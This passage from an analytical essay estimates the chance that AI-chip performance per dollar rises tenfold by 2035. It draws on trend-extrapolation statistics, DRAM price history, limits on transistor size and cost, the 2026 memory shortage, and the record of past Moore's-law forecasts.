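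Wider checks give no clear reason to shift a ten-year forecast up or down. In the hindcasts, progress at long horizons was slightly slower than predicted, although the bias was not significant up to 11 years. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation, describes a comparison of expert and statistical forecasts for six energy technologies, in which costs fell faster than every method predicted. It also describes a test in which Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to processor transistor counts up to 2014. All the counts from 2014 to 2018 fell within the predicted range, but four years is a short test for a ten-year forecast.

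### Transistors and memory chips

Farmer and Lafond's table of drifts and volatilities can be used to calculate the chance that a technology's cost falls less than tenfold in ten years. For DRAM, the drift is −0.45 a year, so the expected fall in log cost over ten years is 4.5. A tenfold fall is 2.30 (the natural logarithm of 10), which leaves a margin of 2.20. Without autocorrelation, the standard error is 0.38 × √(10 + 100/36), or 1.36, so the margin is 1.62 standard errors. Under a *t* distribution with 35 degrees of freedom, the chance that DRAM's cost falls less than tenfold is then about 6%.

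| | Transistors | DRAM |
|---|---|---|
| Drift per year | −0.50 | −0.45 |
| Volatility | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Years of data | 38 | 37 |
| Median forecast of the ten-year fall | 148-fold | 90-fold |
| Chance of less than tenfold, no autocorrelation | 0.2% | 6% |
| Chance of less than tenfold, *θ* = 0.63 | 1.2% | 12% |

The two technologies improved at similar rates, but DRAM prices were more erratic, and that alone makes a shortfall many times more likely for DRAM. Autocorrelation doubles the DRAM figure and multiplies the transistor figure by about seven, because widening the distribution slightly has a larger proportional effect far out in the tail. The 0.2% is the least reliable of these numbers, since 53 short histories can't show how often one-in-500 events happen.

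DRAM later provided a real test. *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte*, a 2020 analysis by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, found that the price fell tenfold every five years from 1957 to 2020, which agrees with Farmer and Lafond's drift. From 2010, however, the price fell at a rate of tenfold in about 14 years, or roughly fivefold in a decade, compared with a forecast of 90-fold. The formula gives a 2% chance of a fall that small without autocorrelation, and 6% with it.

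Farmer and Lafond's table gives the length of the DRAM record but not its last year, so the decade from 2010 is only an approximate match. The forecast would have done better with an earlier start. Battle Penguin's *When was the last time RAM was this expensive?* uses a blogger's old receipts to show that prices fell from $76–80 per gigabyte in 2005 and early 2006 to under $6 in late 2016. That is about a 14-fold fall in eleven years, which passes the tenfold mark but is still far below the forecast. The receipts come from one buyer and cover several kinds of memory, so they are only a rough check.

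One bad forecast does not refute the method. If its probabilities are right, about three of the 53 technologies should end up in the worst 6% of their forecast outcomes, and DRAM is an obvious case to pick in hindsight. But DRAM is also one of the few technologies in the sample closely related to AI chips, and its record was among the longest and steepest. A forecaster who relied on that record in 2010 would have been wrongly confident of a tenfold fall.

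The price has since risen sharply. In August 2026 the technology site TechSpot cited a J.P. Morgan estimate that memory prices had risen more than 400% since the start of 2024, largely because of demand from AI. Such a shortage may pass without changing the long-run trend. But memory is the largest component cost in AI chips, so a shortage at the end of 2035 could make T fail even if the cost of making chips had fallen on schedule.

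### What the method gives for T

AI chips are not in Farmer and Lafond's data, so their volatility has to be estimated another way. Across the 53 technologies, faster improvement went with larger fluctuations. A straight line fits the relationship well, with volatility equal to about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement in log cost. Farmer and Lafond don't know why, but they suggest that faster progress may amplify fluctuations or that investors trade risk against return.

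If performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, the rate of improvement is 0.277 a year and the fitted volatility is 0.23. That volatility is not obviously too high, because the recent series for purchased chips has grown unevenly. If we treat the record since 2006 as 20 yearly changes, the formula gives these probabilities for T.

| Assumed doubling time | Median multiple by 2035 | P(T), no autocorrelation | P(T), *θ* = 0.63 |
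|---|---|---|---|
| 2.07 years (GPUs typical in machine learning) | 28 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 2.5 years (long-run estimate) | 16 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 2.95 years (best GPU of each month) | 10.5 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

At the long-run rate, T has a probability of 0.65 to 0.70. Even before any allowance for a break, that is below the 0.88 from Gott's formula, which left out ordinary fluctuations. The volatility is the least certain input, and halving it would raise the 0.70 to 0.85.

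The assumed growth rate matters even more. Using the fastest of these doubling times instead of the slowest raises the probability from about a half to about four-fifths. Autocorrelation makes less difference, and none when the median forecast is close to tenfold, because it widens the distribution around the median and still leaves about half of it on each side.

### Why the tail may be too thin

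These formulas may understate the chance that a trend will break. The model consists of a single permanent drift plus noise. It accounts for breaks only indirectly, because *θ* was chosen to match past errors, including those caused by breaks. This may explain why matching the errors took a *θ* of 0.63 when the estimates from individual histories averaged 0.25. In their later paper, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) acknowledge that they include autocorrelated noise partly to enlarge the predicted errors until they match the observed ones, but they use the lower, averaged estimates. With their value for simple time trends, 0.23, the chance of a DRAM shortfall would be 9% instead of 12%.

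Another reason is the choice of technologies. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and ethanol from Brazil. They applied that screen to each technology's complete history, which a forecaster partway through could not have seen. A technology that improved quickly for ten years and then stalled for twenty might fail the screen, and the record would then omit its broken trend. Nuclear power's costs rose by an average of 0.13 a year in log terms. For several decades, expert forecasts of its costs in the United States were too low by about a factor of three, so people at the time clearly did not think of it as a technology to leave out.

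The data are also somewhat reassuring. Farmer and Lafond say that several of the 53 series contain clear breaks, and the forecasts still worked tolerably well across the sample. If drifts changed substantially from year to year, errors would grow faster with the horizon than the formula allows, and the hindcasts showed no strong sign of that. Farmer and Lafond also found little evidence that extreme yearly shocks were common. However, these results describe typical errors and are less informative about a rare, large slowdown in one particular technology, which is what someone forecasting T would fear.

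### Mixing two scenarios

The simplest repair is to forecast each possibility separately and combine the results:

P(T) = (1 − *q*) × P(T if the trend persists) + *q* × P(T if it breaks)

The age-based prior suggests that *q*, the probability of a break before the end of 2035, is about 0.2. DRAM is a model for the size of the break, since its rate of improvement fell to roughly a third of its former value. If AI chips keep doubling every 2.5 years until the end of 2030 and then improve at a third of that pace, the median multiple by 2035 drops from 16 to 6.3, and the random-walk formula without autocorrelation gives T a probability of 0.31. Weighting the cases with and without a break gives 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.31, or 0.62. If the break comes at the start of the period instead, the result is 0.57.

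Allowing for a break lowers T only moderately because T was already far from certain. It has a much larger effect on a forecast that looked safe. For transistors, the probability of less than a tenfold fall is 0.2% without a break. A 20% chance of a similar slowdown halfway through the decade raises it to 2.5%, and the same chance of a slowdown at the start raises it to about 15%, with nearly all of the risk in both cases coming from the break.

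It would be a mistake to add this mixture to a forecast that already uses a *θ* of 0.63, because that value may partly reflect past breaks, and combining the two would count some of the risk twice. The mixture without autocorrelation gives 0.62 and the single forecast with autocorrelation gives 0.65, so the choice hardly matters for T. The mixture also ignores breaks that speed a trend up, so a forecaster who thinks the recent faster growth may last should give it a separate scenario.

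A Bayesian changepoint model is a formal version of this repair. It divides a history into regimes, each with its own drift and volatility, and estimates when the changes happened. *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2004) extends the model to future breaks by treating every regime's parameters as draws from one common distribution. The next regime will probably resemble past ones if those were much alike, but its parameters are very uncertain if past regimes varied widely. The model uses the lengths of past regimes to estimate how likely the current one is to continue through each period. The forecast then averages over no break, one break at each possible date, and several breaks, weighting each scenario by its probability. The weight on "no break" declines as the horizon lengthens.

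They tested the model on the interest rate of three-month US Treasury bills, using monthly data from 1947. They identified six breaks up to the end of 1997, then forecast the next 60 months with a typical error (root mean squared) of 1.36 percentage points. Three standard methods that ignored future breaks had errors of 2.00 to 2.06 points. The improvement is large, but it comes from forecasts made from a single date. Rates also fell steeply after 2000 in what looks like another break, which gives an obvious advantage to a model that allows for future breaks.

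In *Forecasting and Estimating Multiple Change-Point Models*, Koop and Potter (2004) point out that models with a small, fixed number of breaks usually assume implicitly that no more will come after the last one in the data. This criticism applies well beyond interest rates. Their own model leaves the number of breaks open and lets them fall after the sample ends. If a break is equally likely in every period, the most likely length for a regime is always the shortest one. Koop and Potter instead allow regimes to have a typical length, estimated partly from earlier regimes, and let a new regime's parameters depend on those of the one before. When they applied the model to US inflation and economic growth, they found more breaks than earlier studies had, so many that the result resembled continuous change.

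For a computing trend, these models are more useful as a guide to reasoning than as software to run. The Treasury bill series had about 600 monthly observations and six breaks. The series for AI chips has at most 20 yearly changes and no agreed break, so the model's output would depend almost entirely on the forecaster's priors for how often breaks happen and how large they are. The two-scenario mixture needs the same judgements and makes them easier to see.

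### Experience curves

The methods so far all treat progress as a function of time. Wright's law, which dates from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft production, treats it as a function of experience. It holds that unit cost falls by a constant percentage with every doubling of cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. Under this law, a factory's costs stop falling when it stops producing, however many years go by.

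The two laws often give almost the same forecast. If the log of cumulative production grows by a steady *r* a year, and each unit of that growth changes log cost by *ω*, then log cost changes by a steady *ω* × *r* a year. For DRAM, Lafond and colleagues estimate *r* at 0.634 and *ω* at −0.680, so cost fell about 38% with each doubling of cumulative production. Multiplying the two gives −0.43 a year, close to the drift of −0.45 measured directly from prices.

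Lafond and colleagues compared the two laws on 51 of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, using the same kind of hindcast. The experience-curve hindcasts used the production that actually followed, which a real forecaster would not know. Even with this advantage, the experience curves' errors were only slightly smaller. The gap was clearest at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. When one law was badly wrong, the other usually was too, and in the same direction.

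This is because a good or bad year changes annual output a great deal but barely changes cumulative production. Cumulative production therefore tends to grow exponentially at a steady rate, so knowing it adds little to knowing the date. We would expect experience curves to do much better only where the growth of cumulative production varies widely, as it does for few of the 51 technologies.

This agrees with earlier work by Nagy and colleagues (2013), who compared several such laws in a similar way. As quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), they found that "Wright's law produces the best forecasts, but Moore's law is not far behind", and that errors grew in a regular way with the forecast horizon. Farmer and Lafond say these short-term forecasts were less accurate on average because Nagy and colleagues fitted straight lines instead of using a random walk. Lafond and colleagues cite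 a 2008 test by Alberth in which experience curves did far better than time trends. They warn that their own data come from published examples of experience curves and so may favour technologies that fit such curves.

The choice between the laws matters if production stops growing at its old pace. Suppose DRAM's cumulative production had grown half as fast. A time trend would still predict a 90-fold fall in cost over ten years, while the experience curve would predict about 8.6-fold, below the tenfold mark. For AI chips, a forecaster could use Wright's law to argue for a higher probability of T if they expect purchases to keep growing rapidly, or a lower one if they expect buyers to run short of money. Either argument requires a separate forecast of production, with its own uncertainty.

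Both also assume that production causes costs to fall, but part of the correlation may arise because cheaper products sell in larger numbers. Lafond and colleagues say that the causal link is not established, and they cite cases in which costs kept falling exponentially although experience did not grow exponentially. If the chip market is assumed to keep growing much as it has, they would favour forecasting T with the plain time trend because it is simpler and almost as accurate. The experience curve is better for estimating how costs would change if production grew much faster or slower, provided that production does drive costs down.

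## Evidence about limits, costs and past predictions of the end

So far the forecaster has used only the trend's age and the record of other technologies. They also know that transistors are approaching the size of atoms, that each new kind of chip factory costs more than the last, and that memory chips became scarce in 2026. Each of these facts is some evidence against T. How strong it is depends on how often similar evidence appeared in the past without the trend then breaking, and on whether the limit applies to performance per dollar or to some other measure.

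### Updating by odds

The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. A prior of 0.86 that the trend lasts another decade without a break is 0.86 to 0.14, or about 6 to 1. Updating on new evidence is then a single multiplication:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the trend lasts) / P(evidence if it breaks)

If the evidence is three times as likely when the trend is about to break as when it will last, the fraction is 1/3. The odds that the trend will last then fall from 6:1 to 2:1, a probability of 0.67. Evidence that is equally likely in both cases leaves the odds unchanged, even if it sounds alarming.

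A ratio of three is a strong claim, which a forecaster could justify if engineers had warned of a hard limit before 60% of past breaks but in only 20% of the decades without one. If engineers warn of a limit before every break and also in 90% of the decades without one, the ratio is only 1.1, and the probability that the trend lasts falls from 0.86 to 0.84. Computing trends have had too few breaks for anyone to measure these percentages well, so the ratio is partly a guess. But guessing both percentages makes the forecaster consider how often engineers warn of a limit when no break follows.

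Likelihood ratios from several pieces of evidence can be multiplied only if the pieces are independent once we know whether the trend breaks. Smaller gains from each generation of chips, more expensive factories and a rising cost per transistor probably all occur because transistors have become hard to shrink. Someone who gave each a ratio of three in favor of a break and multiplied them would cut the odds that the trend continues from 6 to 1 to about 1 to 4, mostly by counting the same fact three times. The prior already includes some of this evidence, because the trend survived earlier decades in which engineers worried about limits.

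### Transistor size

A transistor is a switch in which a voltage on one part, the gate, controls a current. An article in the magazine Asterisk describes two obstacles to shrinking it. The first is that the energy needed to flip the switch falls with its size, and once that energy is as small as the energy of random heat motion, the transistor turns on and off by itself. The article cites a 2015 estimate that this happens at a gate length of 4 to 5 nanometres (billionths of a metre), which the industry was expected to reach by 2030. The second is that chipmakers print circuits with light, which can't produce features much smaller than its wavelength. Paolo Gargini, who chairs the industry's roadmap group, expected chipmakers to reach that limit around 2029.

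Neither obstacle is absolute. The heat limit depends on the material, and a team at Tsinghua University claims to have built a 0.34-nanometre transistor from graphene and molybdenum disulphide. But making one in a laboratory is very different from making hundreds of billions on a chip.

The plans of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, are better evidence about the next few years. According to DonanımHaber's *TSMC, 2029'a kadarki yol haritasını açıkladı*, the A14 process, due in 2028, fits 1.23 times as much logic into the same area as N2, which reaches its first products in 2026. A13, due in 2029, fits 1.06 times as much as A14. Together these are a 30% gain in three years, or about 9% a year. At that rate, logic density would grow only 2.4-fold in a decade. T requires 26% a year, so most of the improvement would have to come from something other than denser logic.

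Small gains in density can still matter for cost. In *TSMCも次世代「CFET」の全貌を披露! Forksheetスキップの背景と、世界最小6T SRAM実証で見えた2030年への布石*, 大原 (2026) calculates the effect of A13's 6% area saving on a large chip. At an assumed defect rate, the number of working chips per wafer (the silicon disc they are made on) rises from 53 to 57. That is a 7.5% increase, although each wafer may also cost more.

Chipmakers can also fit more transistors on a chip by stacking them instead of shrinking them. TSMC has demonstrated a small working memory cell built from vertically stacked transistors, and 大原 expects that design to follow the 2029 processes. Stacking gets around the size limit on transistors per chip, but its effect on performance per dollar is less clear, because each extra layer adds manufacturing steps and makes heat harder to remove. The limit on transistor size is therefore strong evidence that density will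 grow more slowly, but much weaker evidence against T.

### Energy per operation

Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a minimum called the Landauer limit. Nvidia's H100 draws 700 watts and does about 10¹⁵ calculations per second on 16-bit numbers, so each takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, over 200 million times the minimum for one bit. The real margin is smaller, since each calculation erases many bits and a reliable switch needs far more energy than the minimum. Even so, this limit seems too distant to stop a tenfold improvement.

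Engineers have improved energy efficiency quickly. In its study of whether AI training can keep growing until 2030, Epoch AI found that calculations per watt on machine-learning GPUs grew by a factor of 1.28 a year from 2010 to 2024, which compounds to about 12-fold in a decade.

Epoch AI studied how large a single training run could be by 2030 if developers kept increasing its computation about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest run would use 2 × 10²⁹ calculations, 5,000 times as many as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI expected hardware to become four times as efficient, the use of shorter numbers in calculations to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts. It judged this feasible. It thought the supply of power would probably limit growth first, followed by the capacity to make chips, especially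 to package them and to supply the fast memory they need.

All these constraints apply to the size of the largest training run. A lack of power could stop that size from growing in 2030 while hardware performance per dollar kept improving, since T includes neither electricity nor the number of chips. A power shortage could still weaken T indirectly, because a buyer with a fixed power supply may pay extra for a chip that does more per watt.

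### Factories and research

Economic limits can stop a trend well before physical ones. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Tuomi noted that the price of a new chip factory had grown roughly exponentially, to $2 billion. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors made a similar argument about research. In chips, a leading example, the industry needs more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of improvement. Growing research budgets can offset that problem for decades, but they can't grow faster than the economy forever.

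TSMC's recent decisions fit this account. DonanımHaber reports that TSMC is putting off the newest and most expensive printing machines, known as High-NA, because its existing ones are still good enough. TechNews' *魏哲家曝先進製程進度！A14 於 2028 年量產，A13 與 A12 接棒 2029 年登場* (2026) reports that TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, said advanced processes keep getting more complex. It now takes years to develop a generation such as A14, build the capacity and reach volume production, so most of the manufacturing technology that could affect T is probably already in development.

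Asterisk, using figures from the consultancy International Business Strategies, reports that the cost of a transistor stopped falling in 2011 and has since risen back to about its 2005 level. Yet computation per dollar on AI chips has doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, so it must depend on more than cheap transistors. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and delivers about 200 times the performance, or 37 times as much per dollar. The comparison weights operations by the number of bits, so the gain doesn't come only from using lower-precision numbers.

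Much of the gain came from getting more calculations out of each transistor. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, credits specialised design as well as better manufacturing. Google's third-generation AI chip, for example, did two to four times as many calculations per second as a leading Nvidia GPU of the time, even though Google used an older manufacturing process. Specialisation can't continue forever either, because once nearly all of a chip consists of circuits for multiplying numbers, there is little left to convert.

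Prices also include profit. The Straits Times' *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* puts Nvidia's gross margin at 75%, so a product that costs $1 to make sells for $4. If competition cut the margin to 50%, it would sell for $2, and performance per dollar would double without any technical progress. T would then need only a fivefold technical gain, or 17% a year. No physical limit rules out such a cut in margins, and a forecaster who looks only at transistors will miss it.

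### Memory prices in 2026

The most recent evidence concerns memory. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* cites an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that worldwide DRAM revenue rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments grew only about 4%, so the average price must have risen about 4.5-fold. The Straits Times carried a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that many servers containing Nvidia's AI chips will cost over 15% more from early 2027 because of higher memory prices.

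A 15% price rise cancels about half a year of progress at the long-run rate, which is a small setback for a ten-year forecast if the rise happens once and then fades. But chipmakers do not expect it to fade quickly. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* quotes the head of the memory maker Micron, who expects supply to be "much tighter in calendar 2027 and 2028", and reports that some people expect the shortage to last into the 2030s. The fast memory in AI chips competes with ordinary DRAM for the same wafers, and three companies make about 90% of all DRAM.

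Memory could also hold T back in a more lasting way, because it accounts for nearly two-thirds of AI chips' component costs. If each unit of performance kept requiring the same amount of memory at the same price, performance per component dollar would improve only 1.5-fold even if everything else were free. T therefore requires cheaper memory or chips with less memory per calculation, and probably some of both, because the price of DRAM fell only about fivefold in the decade after 2010.

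Designers have cut back on memory relative to calculation before. According to Asterisk, the rate at which memory can feed data to a processor rose 30-fold in 20 years, while calculations per second rose 90,000-fold. T counts peak calculations, so it could hold even for chips that spend much of their time waiting for data. If outcome Y depends on running large AI models, a forecaster should account for that risk when estimating Y.

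Rental prices show a much sharper setback than purchase prices, but the two measure different things. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports that by October, rents were 54% higher than at the start of the year for an H100 and 143% higher for an H200. Both figures come from one data provider. They are sensitive to the date, since H100 rents had been about 23% below their January level earlier in the year. They also depend on what counts as a price. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares the $2.74 transaction price with a median advertised rate of $3.53. A forecaster who had defined T by rents instead of purchase prices would have started the decade with a large loss.

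The memory shortage is weak evidence of a coming break, with a likelihood ratio only slightly above one, because a boom in demand would raise memory prices whether or not chips were about to stop improving.

### Epoch AI's model of GPU limits

To get a date from the limits above, a forecaster needs a model of how they affect performance. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022) provides one, based on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. The paper found that transistor size and the number of cores (units that calculate in parallel) explain almost all growth in calculations per second on 32-bit numbers. The model extends both trends as straight lines on a logarithmic scale until each reaches a limit.

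Epoch AI estimated the size of the smallest possible transistor with a log-normal distribution shifted by half a nanometre. It treated 0.7 nanometres as a hard floor. The distribution has a median of 1.5 nanometres and puts 90% of the probability between about 0.9 and 2.8. Once transistors stop shrinking, designers can still increase the number of cores by giving each fewer transistors. The smallest number per core in the data was about 600,000, and the smallest among machine-learning GPUs was 2.4 million. Epoch AI centred its estimate of the minimum number per core between those figures.

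Epoch AI then drew both limits at random 1,000 times and calculated performance each time. In the median case, transistors stop shrinking in 2030 and the number of cores stops growing in 2033. Progress ends between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ calculations per second per GPU, unless a new technology replaces this type of chip. Epoch AI also converted this ceiling into 10²² to 10²³ calculations per dollar over three years of use. Those figures seem to be totals for a whole chip, since 10¹⁴ calculations per second for three years is about 10²² before dividing by the price.

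Taken literally, the model gives T a probability of about 50%. If performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, it reaches ten times its 2025 level in spring 2034, just after the median end date. If it doubles every 2.07 years, it reaches that level in late 2032, just before the median.

There are good reasons not to take Epoch AI's predicted ceiling too literally. Its model leaves out stacked designs and tensor cores, the circuits specialised for AI arithmetic that perform most of the calculations in current chips. Nvidia's H100 already does about 10¹⁵ calculations per second on 16-bit numbers, which matches the top of the predicted range, but it uses tensor cores, so this doesn't refute the ceiling for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The model also leaves out prices and margins. Progress could also fall short of the prediction, because Epoch AI assumed that transistors would keep shrinking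 at the pace of the previous 15 years and warned that rising research costs could slow this.

Data on chips since 2022 can't settle whether the predictions are right, because the earliest predicted end is 2027. Performance per dollar grew 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, which is compatible with both a stop in 2033 and no stop at all. TSMC's plans are better evidence. The name of its "A14" process stands for 14 ångströms, or 1.4 nanometres, which is already below the model's median limit. If these labels were real lengths, going from 2 to 1.4 nanometres would double the density, but TSMC expects only 1.23 times the density. Epoch AI used the labels because they had closely tracked real dimensions in the past, but they no longer do. Chipmakers can therefore pass the limit in name while transistors shrink much more slowly than the model assumed, so the model's dates are less reliable than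 its general conclusion that shrinking will soon contribute little.

Other estimates leave more room for improvement. Epoch AI cites a 2021 analysis that expected density to improve another 20- to 100-fold, and a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra in which the price of computation levels off only after falling about a millionfold. T requires a tenfold improvement. For performance per dollar, a ratio between 1.5 and 2 seems fair for the evidence about transistor size.

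### The record of predicted ends

People have been predicting the end of Moore's law for decades, so a forecaster can check how such predictions turned out. In *Moore's Law hitting the wall in 10 years* (2002), the programmer Hal Finney summarised a typical one, a trade-press report that CMOS, the standard way of making chips, would reach its limits in about ten years with no successor in sight. Chipmakers still use CMOS, but clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, stopped rising around 2004, and the cost of a transistor stopped falling in 2011. The prediction was therefore about right for clock speed and transistor cost, but wrong for density and performance per dollar.

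The same year, Tuomi argued that Moore's law had never accurately described the industry, and that the self-sustaining growth of chips and software was about to end because computing had become too large a part of the economy. He had a good case about the past. Studies of computer prices up to about 1990 mostly found that prices for the same quality fell 20–30% a year, which means halving every 23 to 37 months rather than the usually quoted 18. His forecast did less well. GPU computing power per dollar grew by about 33% a year from 2006 to 2021, well within the 25–43% a year implied by those earlier price falls.

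In 2005 Moore said that transistors were approaching the size of atoms and that the industry had 10 to 20 years before it reached a fundamental limit. By 2025, the end of that range, density was still rising, but slowly enough for his warning to look reasonable. Computing per dollar did not level off between 2015 and 2025, though some readers had taken him to mean that it would too.

Optimists made the opposite mistake of expecting too much progress. Pat Gelsinger, then a senior executive at Intel, predicted in 2008 that Moore's law would continue through 2029. If he meant that performance per dollar would double every 18 months, it should have risen about 400-fold by 2021. At the rate Epoch AI measured for GPUs, it rose about 39-fold. Ray Kurzweil argued in 2001 that whenever one computing technology nears its limit, another takes over, as had happened at least four times. The shift of AI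 work from ordinary processors to GPUs looks a little like that, but GPUs are made of the same silicon transistors, so they face the same limits.

The most useful of these forecasts treated density and cost separately. In *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* (2017), on the blog Bayesian Investor, Peter McCluskey expected density to stop improving around 2021 or 2022, when it would reach the Landauer limit, but expected the cost of AI computing to keep falling about tenfold a decade past 2030. He thought physics was little help in predicting manufacturing costs, so he used experience curves for those. He was wrong about density but has so far been right about cost.

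| Forecast | Transistors | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Trade press, 2002: wall in about ten years | Wrong on density, right on cost | Wrong |
| Tuomi, 2002: self-sustaining growth about to end | Too vague to score | Wrong so far |
| Moore, 2005: fundamental limit by 2015–2025 | Roughly right that progress would slow | Not his claim |
| Gelsinger, 2008: continues through 2029 | Right that density keeps rising | Right on direction, far too fast |
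| Bayesian Investor, 2017: density stops, costs keep falling | Wrong on the date | Right so far |

These few forecasts are not a random sample, and people probably remember failed predictions of the end better than routine correct ones. The forecasts still suggest that a warning about transistors is weak evidence about performance per dollar, because such warnings appeared in decades when performance per dollar kept growing. A warning without supporting evidence should therefore get a likelihood ratio close to one.

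Exponential growth also makes it hard to predict when a trend will reach its limit. A tenfold error in estimating the ultimate limits of chips shifts the predicted date by five years if the doubling time is 18 months, and by more than eight if it is 2.5 years. Both shifts are much larger than the few months Tuomi claimed.

But a warning in 2026 carries more weight than one in 2002, when chipmakers had far more shrinking ahead of them. TSMC's small planned gains are also better evidence than an engineer's worry, because they are what a company with a strong incentive to go faster expects to achieve. The record of past predictions is a reason to give limits less weight, but a forecaster who ignored them entirely would be assuming that a new source of progress will appear every time an old one runs out.

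### The burden of proof

People who argue about trends often disagree over who has the burden of proof. Some put it on whoever expects a break. Chipmakers have overcome every previous barrier that seemed to threaten Moore's law, so someone predicting in 1995, for example, that it would end within a few years would have needed a specific reason. On this view, "exponentials can't last forever" is too vague to count, since it was equally true in every year that the trend continued.

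Others reply that steady exponential growth is the exception and is what needs explaining. It depends on growing investment and a stream of new inventions, any of which could fail. Tuomi wrote that exponential growth "usually ends when it starts to matter". Transistor size also has a known limit, the scale of the atom, so anyone who expected transistors to keep shrinking indefinitely would be ignoring good evidence.

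Much of this disagreement disappears once both sides name a measure and a date. The prior odds then determine who has more to prove. If the prior probability that a trend lasts another ten years is 0.8, the odds are 4 to 1 against a break, so the person who expects a break needs stronger evidence. Gott's formula gives a 60-year-old trend even odds of lasting another 60 years, so over that period neither side has more to prove. For transistor size, the physical evidence already favours a slowdown.

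The odds also show how much evidence a forecaster needs. Moving from 0.8 to 0.3 divides the odds by about nine, so the forecaster should be able to point to evidence about nine times more likely if the trend is about to break than if it isn't. Moving from 0.8 to 0.97 multiplies the odds by about eight and needs similarly strong evidence that the trend will continue. For T, people who expect progress to continue can't treat that as the default either, because T requires 26% growth a year and they must defend that rate.

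### A range for P(T)

In the two-scenario mixture, a prior of 0.8 for ten years without a break gives odds of 4 to 1. For the evidence about limits and costs taken together, a likelihood ratio between 1.5 and 3 in favor of a break seems defensible. The lower figure fits the poor record of past warnings, and the higher one fits if we give more weight to TSMC's plans and the cost of transistors. The probability of no break then falls to 0.73 with the lower ratio and 0.57 with the higher one.

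As before, a break means that after 2030, improvement slows to a third of its earlier rate, and ordinary fluctuations follow the random walk without autocorrelation. These assumptions give the following values for P(T).

| Assumed doubling time | Ratio of 1.5 | Ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.07 years | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 2.5 years | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 2.95 years | 0.43 | 0.37 |

A range of about 0.4 to 0.75 is defensible, and 0.6 is a reasonable single figure. It is slightly above the middle row because growth has recently been faster than the long-run rate and Nvidia's margins have room to fall. The memory shortage is a reason not to go higher.

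Most of the width comes from the assumed growth rate, which moves P(T) by about 0.3. Doubling the ratio for limits moves it by only about 0.06. The severity of a break matters about as much as the ratio, since the 0.53 in the middle row would fall to 0.47 if progress stopped completely after 2030 instead of slowing. Even if a forecaster using the long-run rate knew whether a break was coming, P(T) would be 0.31 with a slowdown after 2030 and 0.70 with no break.

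## Reasoning as if the trend were certain

The forecaster ultimately wants to predict Y, so a probability of about 0.6 for T is only part of the forecast. Y depends on software, customers and money as well as chips, and the first three depend partly on how cheap computing becomes. Including the doubt about T in every estimate is laborious, and it is easy to count the doubt twice or forget it. The forecaster can instead assume T, forecast everything else on that basis, and account for the doubt about T once, at the end.

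### Supposing T

For example, Y might need two things besides cheap computing: someone must write the right software by 2035, and enough customers must buy it. The forecaster assumes T and puts the chance of the software at 0.7. They then assume that T holds and the software exists, and put the chance of enough customers at 0.7. Multiplying the two gives P(Y given T) = 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. These numbers are invented, but the procedure works for any chain of steps. P(T) doesn't appear in the calculation, so someone who gives T a probability of 0.4 can use the same 0.49 as someone who gives it 0.75.

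These estimates assume that T holds, so they should leave out doubts about T, which takes some discipline. A forecaster who is worried about chip prices might lower both estimates to 0.6 to be safe, for a product of 0.36. That would count the worry twice, because P(T) already includes it. Doubts about the software or the customers belong in these estimates, as long as they would remain if computing were certain to get cheaper.

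Supposing T also means supposing a rise of *at least* tenfold. Someone who pictures a rise of exactly tenfold is picturing the smallest rise that satisfies T. At the long-run doubling time of 2.5 years, the random-walk formula without autocorrelation gives a median rise of 16-fold by 2035. Among outcomes of at least tenfold, the median is about 23-fold.

A forecaster who supposes T also has to change some other beliefs. For example, they might start out thinking that the three doubling times considered earlier (2.07, 2.5 and 2.95 years) are equally likely. On the weaker reading of the evidence about limits, T had a probability of 0.73, 0.59 and 0.43 respectively. Because T is more likely if the underlying growth is fast, supposing T raises the weight on the fastest rate from 33% to 42% and lowers the weight on the slowest to 25%. A forecaster who leaves the weights equal will underestimate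 how cheap computing becomes if T is true.

### Believing, predicting and bringing about

A forecaster can suppose T without believing it or telling other people that it will happen. If performance per dollar rises only sixfold by 2035, that would make a prediction of T wrong, but not a forecast of what would follow from T.

Supposing that T happens is harder to separate from asking what would happen if someone made it happen. Suppose demand for AI has an even chance of staying strong, and that T has a probability of 0.8 if it does and 0.4 if it doesn't. P(T) is then 0.6. When T holds, let Y have a probability of 0.7 with strong demand and 0.1 with weak demand. If we learn only that T held, the probability that demand was strong rises from 1/2 to 2/3, because strong demand makes T more likely. P(Y given T) is then 2/3 × 0.7 + 1/3 × 0.1, or 0.5.

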